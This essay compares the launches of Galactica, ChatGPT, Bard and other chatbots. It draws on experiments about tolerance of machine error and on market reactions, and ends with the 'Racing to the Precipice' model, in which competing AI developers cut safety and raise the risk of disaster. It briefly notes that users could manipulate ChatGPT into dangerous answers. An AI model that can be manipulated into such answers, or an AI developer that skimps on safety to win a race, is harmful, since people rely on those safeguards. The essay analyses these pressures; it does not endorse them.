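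OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote sample conversations and ranked replies, and the company adjusted the model towards the kind of reply they preferred. OpenAI credited this method with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but published no figure.

Specialists found ChatGPT's mistakes at once. It made "all the same kinds of mistakes that its predecessors did", according to a piece in Communications of the ACM. AI researchers posted many examples on Twitter, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. On 5 December, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. Its moderators said too few of them were correct, and that the wrong ones looked plausible and were very easy to produce. Many schools also banned ChatGPT, though mainly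 because they feared cheating.

None of this slowed ChatGPT's growth. Estimates for its first two months differ widely: The Verge reported more than 30 million users, while VentureBeat reported an estimated 100 million a month. OpenAI had 100 million weekly users by November 2023 and 300 million by December 2024. It passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The latest count, from 3 December 2026, is more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

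### Five explanations

People may have expected more of Galactica because Meta presented it as a source of scientific knowledge, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT as an experiment. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, told CNET that the trouble with Galactica was that Meta had promoted it as a way to get facts. The companies' warnings explain little, because Meta's were at least as blunt as OpenAI's. Meta warned on its site that there were "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output", even from large models trained on good data. If expectations made the difference, people must have paid more attention to Meta's promotion than to its disclaimers, which is easy to believe.

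On this view, errors should do more damage to a product sold with confidence than to one presented modestly. Google's Bard fits, since its mistake appeared in an advertisement and Alphabet's shares fell. Microsoft's Bing chatbot does not fit, because Microsoft promised up-to-date answers with footnotes and kept the chatbot running despite its errors. *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron’s big day* (O'Brien, 2023) describes one of them, a detailed report of a Super Bowl that was still days away, including the final score. BlenderBot 3 is a mixed case, because Meta got terrible headlines despite its warnings but left the chatbot up.

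Taylor thinks Meta's reputation best explains why Galactica was withdrawn and ChatGPT was not. He told Lambert that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, and that the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with "less reputational baggage". He doubts that a better model would have helped. But Meta had the same reputation three months earlier, when it kept BlenderBot 3 online. The second embarrassment may have hurt Meta more than the first, and Vice did mention BlenderBot when it reported Galactica's withdrawal. Adding that assumption would account for the difference, but it would also make Taylor's explanation harder to test.

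How much a company has to lose in a market may matter more than how well known or liked it is. Microsoft was as famous as Google, but O'Brien observed that it had less to lose with Bing than Google had with Bard, because Bing was a distant second in search and a small part of Microsoft's business.

Errors mattered more in Galactica because it was meant for scientists, and a wrong reference can ruin a literature review. The general public could use ChatGPT for things like comic poems, where a wrong line does little harm. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that its early adopters were "very comfortable" with its limitations and expected to double-check its answers, though he did not think most people should have to.

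The two audiences overlapped, though. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, where it soon dominated conversation. Many of the researchers there knew what had happened to Galactica. How people used the system may therefore have mattered more than who they were. Stack Overflow supports this explanation. Programmers there needed correct answers and banned ChatGPT's within a week, while other people kept using the model for songs and letters. Bing is evidence against it, because people use a search engine to find facts, yet Microsoft did not withdraw the chatbot.

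Training in conversation and refusal helped ChatGPT avoid some of the failures that had embarrassed Meta. OpenAI's launch post compared how two models answered a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier model, accepted the premise and said he was very excited. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. A model that challenges false premises is less likely to invent health benefits for crushed glass. On launch day, a VentureBeat reporter who had been disappointed by Galactica's antisemitic output asked ChatGPT whether it knew any antisemitic jokes, and was happy with the safeguards she found. But the safeguards were far from complete, and Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* warned that users could still manipulate ChatGPT into giving dangerous answers.

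The chat format may also have helped, because a user who doubts a reply can question it, whereas Galactica delivered a finished article with its errors in place. Taylor thinks the chat interface was a big part of ChatGPT's success. But BlenderBot 3 was also a chatbot, as was a system that OpenAI demonstrated at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, to almost no interest. Tay was a chatbot too, and its launch was a disaster. A chat format is clearly not enough by itself. Good training combined with free public access might be enough, and neither BlenderBot 3 nor the conference demonstration had both.

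Chance may explain part of the difference. Taylor suspects that Galactica could have succeeded if events had gone differently. OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT, and Galactica would have produced fewer false citations at a lower temperature setting. Early reactions on social media can also prompt more of the same, so a few memorable screenshots may settle a product's reputation before most people have tried it. But this explanation predicts only that similar products will sometimes fare differently. Meta's decisions to keep BlenderBot 3 and drop Galactica fit that prediction, but so would almost any other pair of outcomes.

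All five explanations concern how people reacted, but the company decides whether to withdraw a product. Meta had much less reason than OpenAI to endure the criticism. Taylor said that language models were not a priority for Meta at the time, and the company's spokesperson told CNET that it had no plans for a product. Meta lost little by taking down the demo, especially as researchers could still download the model. OpenAI soon had many users, and language models were its whole business. If Galactica had attracted a million enthusiasts in its three days online, Meta might have kept the demo up despite the same criticism.

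Comparing two launches cannot show which of these causes mattered. Expectations, reputation, audience and training all favoured ChatGPT, so any one of them, or any combination, would fit the result equally well, as would luck. The launches were also not independent, because OpenAI's team had just watched Galactica fail when they released ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview". The order may have affected the public too. Pineau recalled that hallucinations surprised people in November 2022 and would hardly have been news a year later, and ChatGPT's errors may have been less surprising because people had already seen Galactica's. Measuring how much each cause contributes requires keeping the errors the same and changing one factor at a time, as psychologists have done in experiments on expectations.

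## What experiments show about tolerance for machine error

Three years before ChatGPT, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an imitation of the email program Outlook for an experiment reported in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* Its assistant highlighted meeting requests and offered a shortcut to the calendar. People in a pretest expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50%, low enough to disappoint most of them.

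The assistant, which highlighted meeting requests in emails, came in two versions. Each handled 20 emails and got ten right. One version mostly raised false alarms by highlighting sentences that didn't ask for a meeting, and the other mostly missed real requests. The study had 400 people work through the emails with one of the versions, and 325 of them passed the attention checks.

| Version | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy as users judged it | Acceptance, out of 7 |
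|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | 8 | 2 | 71% | 5.65 |
| Mostly misses | 2 | 8 | 58% | 5.12 |

Users therefore judged two equally accurate products to be 13 percentage points apart. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite ranking, because developers commonly believed that false alarms annoyed people more than misses. The researchers think the ratings differed because misses take more effort to recover from. A user can ignore a needless highlight, but after a miss has to read the email closely and enter the meeting by hand.

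A chatbot's refusal resembles a miss, since the user gets nothing and has to do the work. A hallucination is harder to classify because it takes no effort from the user at the time but, unlike a needless highlight, doesn't look wrong and may cause problems later. This might help explain why people found the evasive BlenderBot dull and tolerated ChatGPT's confident mistakes, though the email experiment included no errors of that kind.

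Some participants also spent a few seconds beforehand with a gauge showing that the assistant was right half the time, examples of its decisions, or a slider for trading misses against false alarms. Among users of the version that missed meetings, this preparation raised acceptance from 4.56 to 5.23. It made no significant difference for the other version, or for the two versions combined. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that preparation helps only when users would otherwise be disappointed. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since the results for the gauge and the slider each rest on fewer than 20 people. The slider had the clearer effect. The effect of the gauge, the closest of the three to a warning label, was not significant by the usual standard.

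In a separate study with 116 usable responses, a gauge showing that the assistant was right half the time lowered people's expectations, but not to 50%. People who saw the gauge estimated the assistant's accuracy at about 68%, compared with 79% for those who did not. OpenAI's warning about ChatGPT contained no number and probably changed expectations less.

Low expectations do not always help a product. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports that people led to expect a lot from an adaptive AI interface believed it improved their performance, even when the system did nothing. The two results are compatible if high expectations make a product seem better until users notice its failures. Users will notice a missed meeting but may overlook an invented reference.

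A product's description can set expectations too. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) notes that Microsoft introduced Tay as an AI with "no chill" and XiaoIce as an "empathetic ear", which may be another reason, besides censorship, why the two chatbots fared so differently. Tay's teenage persona may also have hurt it, since *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that people judge humanised AI more harshly when it fails. The article also reports that people put more blame on companies that overstated what their AI could do, which supports the view that Galactica suffered from being billed as a source of scientific knowledge.

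### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known experiments on machine error suggest that ChatGPT should have lost its users quickly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school and predict how well real students had done there. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group watched the model make 15 predictions, another made 15 of its own, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Participants saw the correct answers to any predictions they made or watched. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own next ten predictions or the model's.

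The model was more accurate than the participants. In the group that saw both sets of predictions, the model's average error was 23 percentile points and the participants' was 27. Yet people who had seen the model make predictions were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of predictions and rejecting the model, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment.

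Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 1,036 people, who ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as the participants. People who had seen the model at work were still less willing to bet on it, but the correlation was only about 0.15. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it at work, compared with 55% if they had. The aversion may have been weaker because the model had a bigger advantage or because the task was different.

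People tolerated a person's errors more than the model's. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this. Seeing a person's mistakes significantly lowered confidence in the person in only one of the four, even though those mistakes were larger.

Inflated expectations probably contributed. Participants in the airline study who had seen none of the model's predictions expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had seen its predictions still expected about 15, so they overestimated the model even as they abandoned it.

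Other researchers have found cases where people prefer algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) describe a mixed record in *Algorithm appreciation*. People trusted friends over software for book, film and joke recommendations, but sometimes agreed more with a logical argument when they thought it came from a computer. People have also preferred algorithms when estimating quantities or when worried that humans would treat them unfairly. Much of this is consistent with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also had more confidence in the model than in people until they saw it make mistakes.

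ChatGPT kept gaining users even though they saw it make mistakes. One difference is that ChatGPT saves people work, such as writing a letter, while the admissions model saved participants none, because they had to make all ten predictions whichever option they chose. People may also tolerate errors more when they have some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, and the results with Kocielnik's slider suggest the same. Being able to question a chatbot's reply may give a similar sense of control, whether or not the next answer is any better.

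### When one maker's failure counts against another

Aversion to one algorithm explains why Microsoft's failure with Tay restrained Google only if people also treat one company's AI as evidence about another's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that they do. Across 13 studies, 3,724 participants read about a failure in a public service and judged whether a similar failure would happen elsewhere. In one study, 205 people read that Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of home care. Half read that an algorithm was responsible and half that a person was. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

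The difference is modest. Someone picked at random from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than someone picked at random from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the difference appeared again in a nationally representative sample and among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and technology. The last result matters here because the people deciding whether to release LaMDA were experts.

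Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all alike. When they told participants that the systems in use differed greatly, the gap between algorithm and person almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). Mentioning human oversight also removed the gap. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports the same kind of generalisation in four further experiments but attributes it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. Both beliefs could contribute.

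The main studies compare reactions to an algorithm's failure with reactions to a person's, but have no control group that read about no failure. Some of the difference could therefore reflect what people already thought of algorithms. Longoni and colleagues tried to address this in one study by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong, and the difference remained.

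Tay's main fault was offensive behaviour, and *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) provides a closer parallel to that. In its first study, 720 participants read about a chatbot or human assistant that either deliberately downloaded malicious software at work, to have an excuse for falling behind, or made a harmless download. Those who read about the malicious download thought worse of that kind of assistant in general, and the effect was about equally strong for chatbots and humans. In a second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants were asked about all AIs or all humans. This time the misdeed damaged the reputation of AIs but not of humans.

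After Tay, people might therefore have seen a racist reply from a Google chatbot as another failure by the same kind of machine. In the launch rule, that would raise k, the cost of each error, even for a company that has not yet made one. Wang and Laufer (2025) describe five ways one organisation's crisis with generative AI can spread to others in its sector, though their argument is conceptual rather than experimental.

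The same reasoning implies that Galactica should have hurt ChatGPT, but it did not visibly do so. One possible reason is that many of ChatGPT's users had probably never heard of Galactica. In a supplementary study, Longoni and colleagues described the same scandal as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected failure more from another algorithm (5.14 out of 7) than from another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). A failure may also do less harm to other AI products when people blame the company, and many of Galactica's critics blamed Meta.

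Expecting errors is also different from punishing them. Longoni's participants rated how likely a second failure was, and some also said whether they would apply for the service, but they did not say how angry they would be. If Galactica made ChatGPT's errors less surprising, an early failure could both discourage rivals from launching and make the public more forgiving of whoever launches next.

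### Whether success spreads too

Nate Silver's statistical model correctly called all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election and won over journalists who had mocked such methods. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that this enthusiasm depended on the perfect score and would not extend to algorithms that visibly made mistakes. Yet people were enthusiastic about ChatGPT even though it made mistakes from its first day.

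*Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people judged AI by what is easy or hard for humans, so they read too much into its failures on easy tasks and its successes on hard ones. By this logic, ChatGPT should have impressed people too much by writing a passable sonnet or a working computer program in seconds, since most people find both hard. Its bad arithmetic should also have badly damaged its reputation, and it did attract ridicule in the first weeks. The theory explains both reactions, but it cannot predict which would be stronger without data on how often users saw each kind of answer.

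The researchers also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), users drew strong conclusions from how closely unhelpful answers resembled human ones. A wrong answer that sounds like something a sensible person might say may therefore reduce trust in a chatbot less than an equally wrong answer that sounds strange, such as Galactica's land squids.

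People who think well of an AI after one task tend to expect more of it in the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants who estimated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although its accuracy in the earlier task did not predict its accuracy in the later one.

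That experiment involved a single system. Evidence about how experience with one system affects attitudes to another mostly concerns failure. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. If one company's success affects attitudes to another's product in the same way, ChatGPT would have made people more eager to try Bard. It would also have raised the standard Bard had to meet, making disappointment more likely.

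### Why self-driving cars face a stricter demand

People say they want some machines to perform far better than the average human. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would get in. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. They cite a RAND Corporation estimate that allowing such cars on the road, instead of waiting for near-perfect ones, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

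Part of the reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, so a car slightly safer than average would seem less safe to them than driving themselves. But Shariff and colleagues also found a separate bias against self-driving cars. In a third study of 1,925 people, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Telling people that most drivers overrate themselves lowered their opinion of their own driving by 12 percentile points. It also lowered the level of safety they demanded of human drivers, but had no significant effect on the level they demanded of self-driving cars.

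Lower stakes can't fully explain why chatbots didn't face this demand, since people also ask them about medicines and the law. Shariff and colleagues point to betrayal aversion, in which people respond especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment they describe, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Carmakers had promised safety, while OpenAI had promised very little, so its errors were less of a betrayal.

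A passenger also cannot check the car's decisions before they take effect, whereas a reader can reject a paragraph before acting on it. Most people have a firm, flattering opinion of their own driving, but probably not of their ability to answer random questions about tax or Roman history accurately.

Who adopts a product first may matter as well. In the second of the three studies, 19 of 449 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked among the worst drivers, while only one of 447 said they would ride with a human driver that bad. A chatbot can start with enthusiasts like these because its mistakes mostly affect the people who chose to use it, whereas a dangerous car also puts others on the road at risk.

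The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. Shariff and colleagues asked people about imaginary cars, and they warn that real behaviour could differ and that norms can change quickly. The evidence that people tolerate ChatGPT's errors comes from how they used a product that was already available. If a pollster had asked people in 2021 how accurate a chatbot must be before anyone should consult it, they might have been just as demanding.

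### Errors that users meet repeatedly

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a chatbot user may encounter errors for years. Biswas and colleagues studied how beliefs about an AI's accuracy change with repetition. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether to accept the AI's output or do the task alone. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

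The standard of comparison is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose a user expects 80% accuracy, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers, eight of them right. Ten more answers arrive and only five are right. The new estimate should be

(8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 65%

A user who adjusts their expectation half as much still expects 72.5%. A good first impression can therefore protect a product for some time, and a bad one can hold it back after it has improved.

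This seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people dropped an algorithm after a few mistakes. Both can be true, because a person's belief can change slowly and still reach the point where they switch to the alternative. This seems to have happened in the airline study, where participants still overrated the model when they rejected it.

Outside the laboratory, users may learn more slowly still. Participants in the simulation received feedback on the AI's performance, but a chatbot user often finds out that an answer was wrong only by checking it. If the actual error rate is e and users notice a share c of the errors, they experience an error rate of c × e. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and users catch one error in four, it will seem to be wrong 5% of the time. Trust could then reinforce itself, because people who trust a product check it less and so find fewer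 reasons to distrust it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* cites research on automation bias that points in this direction, in which users of automated systems failed to take account of contradictory information in later interactions. Heavy chatbot users may come to do the same, although they also have more chances to discover errors.

A warning label could interrupt this process by prompting people to check for mistakes. In *EUCA* (2021), lay users who saw a system's accuracy figure mostly concluded that AI makes errors, and accepted this if the figure was within their tolerable range. Some thought they needed to see the figure only once, before using the system. A label like this can prepare new users for mistakes without prompting experienced users to check for them.

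### From individual users to a market

Experiments like these measure how one person responds to one system, but the error rate a whole market tolerates also depends, among other things, on which users stay. A participant who dislikes the email assistant still has to finish the task and fill in the questionnaire, while a dissatisfied chatbot user can leave. If 40 of 100 users quit because of a product's errors, a survey of the remaining 60 will show more tolerance than a survey of all 100 would have, even though nobody has become more tolerant.

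The experiments also leave out journalists and investors, whose reactions may lead a company to withdraw a product even when its users are content. A half-point difference on a seven-point acceptance scale is little help in predicting how journalists or investors would react, or how many users a company would lose.

Above all, the participants in these studies made their choices without seeing whether others had tolerated the machine's errors. In December 2022, anyone reading the news, including managers at Google, could see how many people had signed up for ChatGPT despite its mistakes.

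## How a rival's success raises the cost of waiting

Google remained cautious at first despite ChatGPT's success. About a week after the launch, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, defended that caution at a staff meeting. Employees had asked whether the company was losing its edge to less cautious start-ups. The two executives feared that a chatbot's mistakes could taint Google's more trusted products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which cites CNBC. For example, people who saw a Google chatbot produce hateful misinformation might lose confidence in their search results. Dean said Google wanted language models in real products but that it was "super important we get this right". He also said some competitors' models would "make stuff up" when unsure.

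In terms of the launch rule, e* = (G + W) / (Nk), Pichai and Dean were arguing that k, the cost of each error, was higher for Google than for OpenAI. They had just seen the public welcome ChatGPT and evidently did not expect people to be as forgiving of Google. A Google employee who worked on AI suggested in a Washington Post report, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that OpenAI could get away with more for now because it seemed newer and had "fewer sins to pay for". Yet Google began opening its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. If k was still high, either Bard was much more accurate than its predecessors or W, the cost of waiting, had grown a great deal. Google said it had improved the accuracy and safety of LaMDA, the model behind Bard, over the years, but there is better evidence that the cost of waiting had grown.

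### From "code red" to release

By January 2023 Google had issued a "code red" around launching AI products and proposed a "Green Lane", a faster process for assessing their potential harms. According to a company presentation that The New York Times saw, Google would press the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly, and it would find ways for product teams to carry out reviews themselves. It would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

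Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that he found this disappointing. He promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. Altman was probably right about the word, though his own company's launch had prompted the change.

A faster review can raise the error rate a company accepts at release, even if no reviewer becomes more tolerant. Suppose three reviewers would accept error rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. If each has a veto, the limit is 1%. If the company speeds up the review by removing the strictest reviewer's veto, the limit rises to 3%.

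Something like this seems to have happened at Google in March 2023. Two employees who reviewed the company's AI products tried to stop the launch of Bard because they believed it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to the New York Times article excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* Google released it anyway. The article draws on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Those sources may include people who lost the argument, but it is hard to doubt that the reviewers objected and Google went ahead.

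Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft was due to present its own chatbot. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that Pichai called Bard an "experimental conversational A.I. service" and offered it first to a select group of testers. Fox Business, paraphrasing the company, reported that Google often reassessed its conditions for releasing products and, because there was so much excitement, wanted to get Bard to testers "even if it wasn't perfect". Public excitement is a reason to launch sooner regardless of the product's error rate.

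Google's public statements emphasized caution more. In January, spokesperson Lily Lin said the company needed to consider the broader effects of such innovations on society and was still testing its technology internally. In February, Pichai told staff in an email that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. In reply to the reports about their reviewers, Google and Microsoft said they had limited the scope of the first releases and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content.

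Google did limit Bard's release, opening a waiting list on 21 March for people in the United States and Britain. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education* (2023) reports that Bard had its own web page, separate from Google Search, that a message in the prompt box warned of incorrect answers, and that Google's demonstration included a mistake about houseplants. The waiting list reduced N, the number of answers, and the warning and separate page probably reduced k. Part of the apparent jump in Google's threshold therefore came from offering a smaller and more modest product than a chatbot built into search.

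Google also looked for questions where errors would matter less. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, told The Wall Street Journal that generative AI was most useful for queries with no one right answer, which the company calls NORA. But answers to such queries can still be false. People who used tools built on LaMDA said that some had recommended restaurants that did not exist.

A follow-on launch is a release that a company brings forward because a rival's product has succeeded. Bard looks like one, although Google might have released something similar soon anyway. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, and Reid said the company had been demonstrating search products with generated answers internally since early that year. But Google had also rejected or postponed such releases for years, and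 the date of the announcement and the talk of excitement both suggest that ChatGPT led it to release Bard sooner.

### Why waiting became expensive

Timnit Gebru had thought Google lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. To explain the change, she told The Washington Post that after ChatGPT, Google might see language models as consumer products that could make money in their own right, and a rival's model as "a threat to their core business". In the launch rule, the first belief raises G and the second raises W.

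A small threat to a very large business can outweigh a lot of embarrassment. Take the earlier hypothetical incumbent, with a gain of $10 million, a billion answers and a cost of $4 per error, which accepts an error rate of 0.25% when waiting costs nothing. If it expects a delay to cost $283 million, about one-thousandth of Alphabet's revenue in 2022, the acceptable rate becomes

e* = ($10 million + $283 million) / (1 billion × $4) ≈ 7.3%

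The result shows how an incumbent's established business, the main reason for its caution while it has no serious rival, becomes a reason to hurry once a rival threatens that business. The other figures are invented, so the result can't be used to estimate Google's actual threshold.

Google also risked losing people. Leading researchers had already left to found start-ups such as Cohere and Adept, and employees told The Washington Post that engineers who stayed were frustrated. David Ha, who had recently left, tweeted that if Google didn't "start shipping" it would be remembered for training the people who deployed the technology elsewhere. Losing researchers may make later products harder to build, so the harm grows the longer a company waits.

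Some of the pressure was financial and unrelated to ChatGPT. Technology shares had fallen sharply in 2022, and in January 2023 Google laid off 12,000 employees. In his letter about the cuts, Pichai twice mentioned the company's early investments in AI. Managers under pressure to show growth might have taken more risk with any promising product, and ChatGPT made a chatbot the fairly obvious choice.

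### What investors were punishing

Google advertised Bard with a short animation on Twitter. In it, a user asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old, and Bard replies, among other things, that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first such pictures in 2004.

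Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google presented Bard and other products at an event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to the Reuters report carried in The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023). Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, but it had published the advertisement before starting a round of testing with outside testers that week. Jingjing Zhang of the Kelley School of Business recalled that employees criticised Pichai for a "rushed, botched" announcement and that Google then asked staff to help correct Bard's bad answers by hand.

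If investors were punishing the error, the lesson for managers was that k was enormous and they should wait. If investors were punishing signs that Google had fallen behind, waiting was the expensive option. There are several clues to which it was:

- Microsoft's shares rose by 3%, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. Microsoft was using the same general kind of technology, so investors who had simply learned that chatbots make mistakes should have marked it down as well.
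- Alphabet's shares slid during the Paris event, which a news report kept by the AI Incident Database took as a sign that investors had hoped for more from it.
- Alphabet had just had a disappointing fourth quarter because advertisers were spending less, according to Fox Business' *Google shares plummet after chatbot 'Bard' gives bad answer* (2023).

The analysts whom Reuters quoted mostly talked about competition. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft would threaten Google's core business, though he thought the worry might be overblown. Gil Luria of DA Davidson said Google had been scrambling to catch up in search and rushed the announcement as a result, which led to the wrong answer. On that view, the error mattered to investors partly as evidence of Google's competitive position, and the same error would have cost a company with no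 rival much less.

Economists usually try to measure the effect of news with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, predict its return for the day on that basis, and subtract:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

This works well when only one important thing happens to the company that day. Alphabet had a public error, a disappointing event and a rival's presentation within about 24 hours, so the subtraction gives a single figure for their combined effect.

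Effects on rivals can also distort estimates of a company's loss, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) illustrates with the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD, an index that includes AMD rises too. Intel's predicted return is then too high, and its loss looks worse than it was. This distortion was probably small for Alphabet. If Microsoft made up 10% of an index, a 3% rise in its shares would lift the index by only 0.3%.

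Other episodes show that investors react to both kinds of news, at least when they come separately. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) examined AI failures at five American firms and found an average abnormal loss of 21.04% over a short period. With so few firms, one bad case can heavily affect the average. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) observe that much less is known about how markets price the risks of using AI than about its benefits.

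Alphabet has also lost value around rivals' releases when it had made no error of its own. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that its shares fell by 4.2% around investors' delayed reaction to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and by 6.5% around the release of another, Kimi K3. These figures are raw price changes, and other important news came out in both periods. Microsoft fell by only 0.5% around Kimi K3's release, so Alphabet's fall may have had a cause specific to the company. Even so, the two falls make it plausible that much of the $100 billion loss reflected competition. No event study has divided that loss between Alphabet's error and competition, and Luria's account suggests that the two may not be cleanly separable.

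Google's behaviour is easier to interpret. It opened Bard to the public six weeks later, as one would expect if its managers thought falling behind was the greater danger. That February, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commented that market swings of around $100 billion seemed to have changed how developers weighed risk.

### The same pressure at Microsoft and Meta

Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, argued for speed more bluntly than anyone at Google did in public. In an internal email in March 2023, which The New York Times saw, he called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. When the industry moves to a new kind of technology, he wrote, the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run simply because it started first, and "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

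Schillace's claim about winners implies a higher W, and his claim about fixing things later implies a lower k. He offered no evidence for either in the lines that became public, and Pichai had told his own staff nearly the opposite about being first. The email shows only what one executive thought.

At Meta, employees shared internal memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI, according to one employee who spoke to The Washington Post. Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research there, replied that Meta was always trying to keep its reviews efficient but that "the priority is to make the right decisions". Meta had withdrawn Galactica two months earlier, and some staff had apparently concluded from ChatGPT's success that the company was being too careful.

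### How racing lowers safety

Researchers had been modelling this kind of pressure for a decade, usually with a much worse outcome in mind than a wrong answer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

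A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − h, where h measures hostility between the teams. If h is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If h is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. The level of safety that the teams settle on follows in five steps:

1. All n teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n.
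2. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ.
3. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − h). Winning instead of losing therefore gains it sh, and the expected benefit of the cut is εsh/μ.
4. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected cost is ε/n.
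5. Teams stop cutting when benefit and cost are equal, at sh/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (hn)

If μ is at least hn, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(hn). The teams limit their cuts to safety because a less safe prize is worth less to the winner.

With μ = 1 the results are:

| Teams | Hostility h | Safety s | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
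| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

More rivals and more hostility increase the danger. A larger μ reduces it, because skill then matters more to the result and a team gains less by skimping.

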